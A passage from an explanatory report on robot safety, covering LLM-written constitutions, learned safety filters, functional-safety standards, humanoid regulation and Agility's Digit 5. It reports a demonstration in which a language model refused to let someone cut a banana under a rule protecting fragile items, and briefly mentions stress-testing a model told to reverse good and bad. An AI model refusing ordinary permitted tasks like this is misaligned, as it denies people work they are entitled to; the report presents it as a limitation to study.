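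The language model refines these constitutions automatically. It generates a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, amends the rule to handle it and repeats the process. For Asimov's First Law, the surgery example leads to an amendment about minimising harm.

The researchers tested 339 constitutions on questions about whether an instruction was undesirable. The questions drew on the altered photographs, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. In a second test, they prompted the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched people's.

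| Rules in the prompt | Normal model | Model told to reverse good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues report as their main result that the best constitution averaged 84.3% across the normal and artificially corrupted models, compared with 58.6% for no rules. Most of that gain comes from the corrupted model, and the normal model gains only four percentage points. The comparison also favours the constitutions, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. Amendments helped many generated constitutions but made the Three Laws worse.

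The best constitution has 128 rules and about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, so people could inspect it but few would read it all. A 32-rule version with 12,545 characters averaged 82.3% and is a better choice if people are meant to review the rules.

Written rules have the same faults as formal ones. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items, though fragility is a poor proxy for whether something must not be cut. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution can be perfect and that a model needs common sense to interpret one. The language model supplies this common sense and also decides whether an action breaks a rule, so no theorem guarantees that its decision will be right. The researchers advise against using their constitutions where a robot needs a safety guarantee.

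A second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models could apply such knowledge to a particular robot. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. From video, GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Another test paired each of 164 images with a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The models had to point to objects that the robot could handle, but they pointed to forbidden ones in 38.6–75% of cases. They were much better at recognising a danger in text than at applying a stated limit to what a robot sees.

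Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's latest planning model for robots follows physical safety instructions better than its predecessor and other frontier models. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced a further benchmark that tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when uncertain. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule-following still don't adequately measure whether a model understands hazards. Their own benchmark has 1,632 tasks, 540 of which cover longer sequences of events. For a designer drawing up an unsafe set, recognising hazards matters more than following rules, because a model that follows a given list perfectly may add nothing to it.

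### Learning the unsafe set from images

Some harms are easy to recognise in a photograph but hard to define with a formula. For example, a formula for the positions of a bag and its sweets that lead to a spill would be very complicated. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore learn the unsafe set from labelled images.

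Their latent safety filter starts with recordings of robots that succeed, fail and move at random. From these, it trains a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z and predicts how z will change after each action. People label images as safe or failed, and a second network learns a margin ℓ(z) that is positive for safe images and negative for failures. The filter then estimates

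V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)]},

where z′ is the predicted next state and E averages over the model's predictions. As in ordinary reachability analysis, a negative V means that the robot can no longer avoid a failure, but here both the model and the unsafe set are learned. When V approaches zero, a learned safety policy takes over.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, because they could calculate the correct answer. After training on 2,000 random runs, the filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.984 out of 1. In a simulated manipulation task, the robot could push and tilt objects but not topple them. The filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with using an imitation policy alone, so more than a third remained. On a real arm, the filter let people pull on an open bag of sweets but corrected movements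 that would have spilled them.

The filter sometimes prevented a spill by stopping the robot from lifting the bag at all. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) traced this partly to the yes-or-no labels. A network trained on them often gives nearly the same value to all safe states, with a sharp drop at the boundary with unsafe ones. A barrier filter needs a gradual slope to compare the safety of different actions. The researchers changed the training so that the margin falls gradually, and also trained the value function on the task policy's own actions. On a real arm, the share of runs that finished the task safely rose from 38% to 80%.

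They also proved that a gradual margin limits how sharply the value can change, but only if nearby states do not move apart too quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the distance between two nearby states must grow by no more than about 1% per step. A toppling bottle is likely to break this condition, because a small difference in its lean grows rapidly as it falls.

Learned sets cover spills and toppling, which most formal specifications omit, but any proof then applies only to the states the network classifies as unsafe. If ℓ is positive for an image in which clear water has run under the laptop, that state will count as safe even if V is calculated perfectly. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even an exact solution could assure safety only relative to the training data behind the world model and the classifier, and their solution is approximate.

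Test accuracy can also understate the risk. By the 3/n rule, a classifier that correctly labels 300 test images of spills could still miss up to 1% of similar ones. The safety policy then searches for actions that the filter rates highly, which may lead it towards the classifier's mistakes, an effect that ordinary test images don't reproduce.

The method also assumes that camera images show whether a failure has happened, but an image can't show the bacteria that a knife carries from raw chicken to salad. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that latent filters alone do not establish that a robot respects privacy or acts only with permission. A learned specification can therefore leave out harms too, and the omissions are harder to find because there is no written list.

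### Inferring rules from demonstrations

Demonstrations are another source of rules, because people often avoid hazards without mentioning them. If someone repeatedly takes a longer path than necessary, the shorter one may break an unstated rule.

Suppose a path over the laptop takes four seconds and a path around it takes six. A common model of human choice gives each path a probability proportional to e^(−time). Without a rule against the shorter path, the demonstrator would take the longer one about 12% of the time, and the chance of taking it three times in a row would be 0.12³, or about 0.2%. With the rule, that chance is 100%. Three demonstrations of the longer path are therefore almost 600 times more likely with the rule than without it.

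The software still has to work out what the rule is. "Never cross the laptop" and "never cross the left half of the table" fit the three demonstrations equally well. Demonstrations with the laptop moved would show which is right, and demonstrations with a dry sponge would then show whether the rule applies only to water. If nobody in the recordings has a reason to put metal near a microwave, the recordings contain no evidence of a rule against it.

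It is also hard to infer a safety rule from records of good behaviour alone. A rule that permits everything fits the records, and so does one that permits only the recorded movements, which would stop the robot from doing anything new. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) searches for short temporal-logic formulas that fit the examples and permit as little else as possible. These formulas are easier to inspect than a neural network and work with an ordinary verifier. However, they are still guesses about what the demonstrators meant, and people are poor at checking them by hand.

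### When an incomplete list is enough

Researchers in formal methods can reply that an incomplete specification can still be useful. A rule against collisions still prevents collisions even if the designers forgot about spills, and people can inspect the list of rules and add to it after an incident. Marra and colleagues similarly argue that explicit rules let people trace which symbols led to a decision and correct a wrong one, which is much harder if the rules exist only as a training signal.

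The ability to add rules is the strongest part of this reply. If a specification is φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, adding another rule can only reduce what the robot may do, so every harm that the old list excluded stays excluded. By contrast, retraining a classifier on spilled coffee may change how it classifies spilled sweets. Engineers must still recompute the invariant safe set after adding a rule, because the new rule may leave the robot with no safe action. An exception, such as letting the care robot touch a patient, weakens an existing rule and can bring back harms that the rule used to prevent.

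Inspection is a weaker argument, because experiments by Siu and colleagues show that people may well approve a formula that permits failure even after reading it. The experiments did not test whether people notice when a harm is missing from a list, which may be easier when each rule has a plain title such as "no liquids above electronics". Example runs and counterexamples can help people check the formulas themselves.

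Whether designers can build a list of unsafe states from incidents depends on how often the incidents happen and how severe they are. In a fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation will appear after about ten hours on average, while one that occurs once in ten million hours will take about 14 months. Waiting for an incident before adding it to the list may be acceptable if the harm is a dented box, but not if a patient dies. Designers can learn from human accidents first, as ASIMOV does with US hospital records, which add about 500,000 injuries a year. Those records will still miss accidents that only a robot could cause, such as a humanoid losing power on top of someone.

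The reply therefore works when a robot does a few known tasks, sensors can measure the listed harms directly, and the first unlisted accident is likely to be minor. A warehouse robot that moves sealed boxes away from people comes close to meeting these conditions. The reply fails for a general household robot if its makers present a proof about collisions as a proof of safety, because the theorem would not cover many of the harms people care about.

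A designer can still combine a proved list with a learned one, provided the learned filter cannot permit an action that the proved guard blocks. If the two leave no action in common, the proved guard takes priority. For the robot with the full cup, a learned spill filter would normally keep braking gentle, but if a box fell in the robot's path, the collision guard would brake hard and spill the water. Under these rules, the collision theorem holds however bad the learned filter is, though a bad filter can still miss spills or stop the robot from working.

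## What robot safety standards require and accept

Premise 5 is that the collision guard runs correctly and on time. A theorem about barriers or shields can't establish this, because memory chips fail and cables come loose. Industry dealt with this problem long before robots had neural networks, using an approach called functional safety. It treats a guard as equipment with a failure rate, and standards set the highest rate allowed.

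### From a hazard to a failure rate

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they go through the machine's life, including cleaning and repair, list what could hurt someone and estimate each risk. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, they first try to design the hazard out, for instance with a weaker motor, then guard against what remains, and rely on warnings only for what they couldn't guard against. A guard that depends on the control system is a safety function, such as stopping the wheels when a person comes within two metres.

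Under ISO 13849-1, the required reliability depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. For braking on a heavy robot in a busy aisle, where the robot could break someone's leg but people can usually step aside, the standard's decision tree gives performance level d. If people could not step aside, it would give level e. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) that cover similar ranges of reliability.

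| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act. A scanner fault that stops the robot isn't counted as dangerous.

Level d, the usual requirement for industrial robots, still allows some failures. A fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously accumulates 8.76 million hours a year, so each safety function would fail dangerously between one and nine times a year across the fleet. Such a failure injures someone only if a person gets in the robot's way before anyone finds the fault.

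### How a guard earns its rating

Few single components are reliable enough for level d, so engineers usually install two channels, either of which can stop the robot. Suppose each channel develops a dangerous fault at a rate λ of once in 100,000 hours, and a test every T hours finds any fault. The function is lost only if the second channel fails before a test finds the fault in the first. The first fault arrives at a rate of 2λ and lasts T/2 on average, so the function fails at a rate of about

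2λ × λ × T/2 = λ²T.

If the two channels fail independently, the rate at which both fail is 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with a yearly test and 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ with a daily test. A power surge or a leak can disable both channels at once. If 2% of faults do this, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, however often the tests run. The total is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ with yearly tests, which is slightly too high for level d, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ with daily tests, which meets it. Testing more often than daily would barely lower the total, so to reduce it further the designers would have to separate the channels better.

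The rates also add up along the chain from sensor to brake. A scanner at 3 × 10⁻⁷, a controller at 10⁻⁷ and a brake at 7 × 10⁻⁷ each meet level d, but their combined rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ is too high for that level.

The standards treat the timing half of premise 5 similarly. A separate timer, called a watchdog, stops the robot if the safety controller misses a deadline, and a lost signal has the same effect as a stop command. Agarwal's filter would be hard to justify as a safety function because it lets the policy's original command through when it finds no safe one.

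Software errors need a different method because they don't occur at random. A bug is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it arrive. The standards therefore prescribe how to develop the software, with traced requirements, reviews and tests that become stricter at higher safety levels. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods such as mathematical proof from SIL 2 upwards, but strongly recommends them only at SIL 4, a level that machinery standards don't use.

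A manufacturer can therefore certify a guard without proving any theorem about it, but a barrier filter with a correctness proof has no rating if it runs on an ordinary computer alongside the learned policy. A proof covers the guard's logic and a rating covers the equipment that runs it, but neither shows that assumptions about the environment hold, such as the floor being dry.

### The rules for industrial robots

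ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, which ISO (2025) treats as an "incomplete machine" because an arm without a tool or a task has few definite hazards. Part 2 covers the finished installation. According to *Warning! Explicit Content*, Machine Design's interview with the robot maker Teradyne, the new Part 2 deals separately with the application and the robot cell, and explicitly covers the tool, the workpieces and the safeguards. An arm holding a knife can need quite different guards from the same arm holding a sponge.

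The revision also relaxed some requirements. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, very weak robots that pose no significant hazard now form Class I and usually need only level b. Nearly all others are in Class II and keep the stricter requirements. ANSI, the American standards body, says the changes also include a maximum-force test for Class I robots and cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.

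The 2025 edition also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It described four safety methods. In the first two, the robot stands still while a person is in its area, or a person guides it by hand. The other two, which are the important ones for robots that keep working near people, limit how close a moving robot may come and how hard it may touch someone.

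### Keeping a distance

In the first of these methods, speed and separation monitoring, the robot must come to rest before a person can reach it. The specification gives the minimum distance as

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the reaction time, T_s the stopping time, and B the distance the robot covers while braking. C allows for how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them, and Z for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the person's speed isn't measured, the specification sets it at 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

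The formula was developed for robot arms, but it also works for the braking robot. At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s, the robot stops 0.6 s after the sensor detects someone. In that time, the person moves 0.96 m at 1.6 m/s, while the robot travels 0.15 m before it brakes and 0.375 m as it brakes. The total is 1.485 m before adding C and Z.

The last column below adds 0.1 m for measurement error and 0.85 m for an outstretched arm, a figure from ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards.

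| Robot's speed | Distance before allowances | Distance with allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.33 m | 1.28 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.52 m | 1.47 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.96 m | 1.91 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.49 m | 2.44 m |

Slowing the robot from 1.5 to 0.25 m/s cuts the first distance by 78% but the second by only 47%, because the second includes an allowance for arm length that doesn't shrink with speed. Sensors that can detect a hand as well as a torso therefore help a lot when designers want robots to work close to people.

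The calculation by Mitsch and colleagues is similar, but it lets the robot speed up until its next decision. With a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, their robot would need a distance of about 1.83 m. The 1.485 m distance assumes that the robot can't exceed 1.5 m/s, so the speed limit must itself be a safety function. If only the learned policy keeps the robot within the limit, the designers have to use the longer distance.

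The formula also assumes that people approach at 1.6 m/s. If someone runs at 3 m/s towards a robot that reacts when they are 1.485 m away, they collide after 0.35 s, while the robot is still moving at about 0.75 m/s. The reach allowance would help only if the runner doesn't stretch out an arm. Regulators accept the 1.6 m/s assumption partly because an employer can train workers and forbid running, which is much harder to do with children in a kitchen.

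### When contact is allowed

Power and force limiting, the fourth method, lets the robot touch people. The limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. A robot may press against the chest or hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14 kg load. For a brief impact from which the person can recoil, the limit is twice as high. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, even for a brief impact.

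Pressure has a separate limit because a small contact area concentrates the force. The limit for the breastbone is 120 newtons per square centimetre. A force of 140 newtons stays well below this limit when applied through a 2 cm² pad but exceeds it through a 1 cm² edge.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification models the body part as a mass on a spring. The peak force of an impact at speed v is

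F = v√(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h.

Here k is the stiffness of the body part, m_h is its effective mass and m_r is the robot's effective mass, taken as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 12 kg. The specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so the arm reaches the impact limit of 280 newtons at 0.58 m/s. A hand is stiffer but has an effective mass of only 0.6 kg and moves out of the way, so the arm may hit it at up to 1.35 m/s. If the hand is trapped against a table, the lower limit of 140 newtons applies.

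These rules are unusually precise about what counts as harm, which is an advantage over a rule such as "never hurt anyone". They are also narrow, because the volunteers were adults and the limits therefore provide little evidence about infants or frail patients. A blade can also cut at forces far below 140 newtons. The designers of the care robot that washes a patient's arm could use such limits, but they would need evidence about the skin of elderly people.

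### An unverified controller inside certified limits

Ordinary industrial robots already have a hybrid architecture. Nobody has to prove that the program moving the arm is free of mistakes, but a separate certified function monitors speed, force and position, and stops the arm if it exceeds a limit or leaves its permitted area. Replacing the program with a vision-language-action (VLA) model leaves this function unchanged.

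Agility Robotics' legged warehouse robot, Digit, has such a function. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an onboard safety controller that intervenes when the main control system has a bug or "made a bad decision". The controller meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* gives the corresponding chance of a dangerous failure as between 0.00001% and 0.0001% per hour.

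ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers this arrangement as one of three ways to use AI with safety functions: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 takes the second approach.

Engineers still have to redo the hazard analysis when a new policy changes what the robot does. An arm that used to move sealed boxes and now pours solvents has new hazards, even though its speed limit works as before.

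Like any guard, the certified function covers only the hazards it was designed to measure, so it wouldn't detect a robot packing the wrong medicine. A performance level counts only failures of the guard, so it doesn't reflect accidents the guard was never meant to prevent. Some harms also fall outside the standards. Part 2 of ISO 10218 excludes places open to the public and loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids (ISO, 2025).

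### Neural networks inside the safety function

The separation between the guard and the neural network breaks down when the guard itself needs a neural network, for instance to recognise people in camera images. A laser scanner can stop a robot for any object in its path, but a robot that has to approach shelves and avoid people must distinguish between the two.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but contains no method for assessing a neural network that detects people. Its two main tools, hardware failure rates and requirements tracing, don't fit such a network well. A network that misses everyone in a dark coat isn't failing from wear, and reviewers can't trace a requirement such as "detect crouching people" to particular weights.

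Suppose people approach a robot ten times an hour and the neural network that detects them misses one approach in 10,000. It would miss a person once in 1,000 hours, a thousand times the highest rate allowed at level d. Meeting that rate would mean missing at most one approach in ten million, and by the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take 30 million test approaches without a miss. A second sensor of a different type can reduce these requirements, provided the two don't miss the same people. Strictly, the performance level covers equipment faults rather than the limits of what a detector can recognise, but both can lead to injury.

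TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first, extra measures can close the gaps for the second, and no known measures are enough for the third. The report also grades uses by how much influence the AI has on the safety function. A VLA behind an independent certified stop is at the low end, and a network that decides whether a person is present is at the high end. Because TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, a manufacturer can't certify anything against it.

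Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. The series has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance keeps the same three cases in its scope and adds architectures and methods for each. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Agility is contributing to the series and wants it to cover measured performance, including detection of the AI's own failures, and monitoring after deployment to catch conditions that nobody anticipated. These are sensible demands, but neither supplies the 30 million approaches.

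The EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, as well as such systems built into a machine. The regulation also requires a self-evolving control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to be able to record data about its safety decisions.

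Lawyers can dispute whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights are fixed after training. On a narrow reading, a person detector with fixed weights would not need the independent assessment, although it could miss people just as easily as one that keeps learning. On either reading, the rule gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function where they can. A VLA that only proposes movements, which a conventional guard can stop, doesn't need the independent assessment on this ground.

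### Humanoids have no finished standard

Most of these rules assume that a robot without power stays where it is, which isn't true of a humanoid. According to ISO's original proposal for a new standard, the existing ones don't cover balancing robots in factories. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

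ISO defines the subject of its new standard, ISO 25785-1, as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In mid-2026 the standard was a committee draft open for consultation, still several stages from publication. It covers only workplaces closed to the public, not homes, and excludes remote-controlled robots. A second part is to cover integrating the robots into real applications. Germany's standards body, DIN, also lists a European version, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, which began in January 2026.

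The law will therefore take effect before the standard is published. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a buyer's guide from Robot Magazine, reported in September that none of five relevant ISO texts had been published and that ISO 25785-1 had no announced date. Manufacturers can still sell humanoids in Europe, but they have to find another way to show that the machines meet the regulation's general requirements. The same humanoid can also need to meet different standards on a production line and in a service role, so a buyer has to decide what it will do before checking whether it complies.

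Agility's history shows why a separate standard is needed. Its third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop, so the company added a safety controller outside the robot. If the controller lost contact with the robot, the robot fell. A lost signal is supposed to produce a safe state, so the measure meant to satisfy premise 5 violated premise 4. Agility then moved the safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. The company still judged this insufficient to protect people nearby, and every Digit it had deployed worked behind barriers.

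### Digit without a fence

On 15 September 2026, Agility Robotics announced a model meant to work without those barriers in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). The company uses "cooperative safety" to mean that the robot shares a space with people but stays at a safe distance, so the design relies on separation rather than gentle contact. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the robot uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down if necessary. The robot also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) adds that an independent safety controller starts a graded response when someone enters the danger area.

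Sitting down is a reasonable answer to the problem of robots with no safe stop, because a seated robot has little height left to fall. But sitting takes time, which increases the distance the separation formula requires. Suppose a humanoid walks at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s, needs one second to stop and two more to sit. It covers 0.6 m before it stands still, and a person walking towards it covers 4.96 m before it is seated. It could topple until then, so the distance must also include its height, which is 1.81 m for Digit 5. The total is about 7.4 m, compared with less than 1 m for a braking robot at the same speed. These times are invented, and few people would keep walking towards a large robot with flashing lights. But a humanoid's safe distance depends far more on how fast it can reach a stable posture than on how fast it can stop walking.

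Limiting the force of contact would be even harder. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg. If its whole body hit someone's chest as a rigid mass, the contact formula would allow a speed of only 0.32 m/s. A real humanoid bends at its joints, so the actual limit might be higher, but a fall would be much faster.

Detecting people is the weak point for certification. Agility runs detection on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and uses NVIDIA's Halos safety system, which was developed from the company's work on self-driving vehicles. Certified hardware can show that the computer executes the network correctly and on time, but not that the network recognises a person crouching behind a pallet. The response to an alarm is conventional, but the alarm depends on this learned model, so if the network misses the person, the independent safety controller isn't triggered.

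In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility describes making humanoid robots safe to work alongside people as a hard problem that is already solved, but its former product chief, Melonee Wise, told Tech Briefs that "there are zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots". Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, this would rule out only failure rates above about one in 22,000 hours, which is more than 40 times the highest rate allowed at level d. Those hours also came from earlier models working behind barriers, so they provide no direct evidence of how well Digit 5 detects people.

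That evidence will take time to collect. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported a plan to deliver the first units in December 2026, but the September announcement put early access in the first half of 2027 and general sales late that year. Bloomberg's report still calls legged humanoids less predictable and more dangerous near people than comparable robots on wheels. For a factory with flat floors, a wheeled base that can brake to a standstill is much easier to certify than a legged one.

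### China's standards programme

China is preparing standards for humanoid robots on a larger scale. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the country's industry ministry opened a draft guideline for public comment in August 2026, with a deadline of 23 September. The draft sets a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. The standards would cover terminology, interfaces, grades of capability, test methods, safety governance and ethics.

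Common tests would make it easier to compare robots, which is badly needed in a country with more than 400 humanoid models. But most of the listed subjects concern how parts of the industry work together, and the number of standards doesn't show how reliable a safeguard must be. For safety, it matters more whether any of the standards sets an allowable failure rate for detecting people and a test for how a robot behaves when it loses power.

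Deployment is also moving faster than the standards. In June the ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies began a programme to get humanoids into regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026, and to build the capacity to deploy them on the scale of ten thousand. Xinhua notes that reflections and dust in factories can disrupt the robots' perception. Ten thousand robots each working 2,000 hours a year would accumulate 20 million hours, enough to measure failure rates near level d within months if the operators record every failure and share the results.
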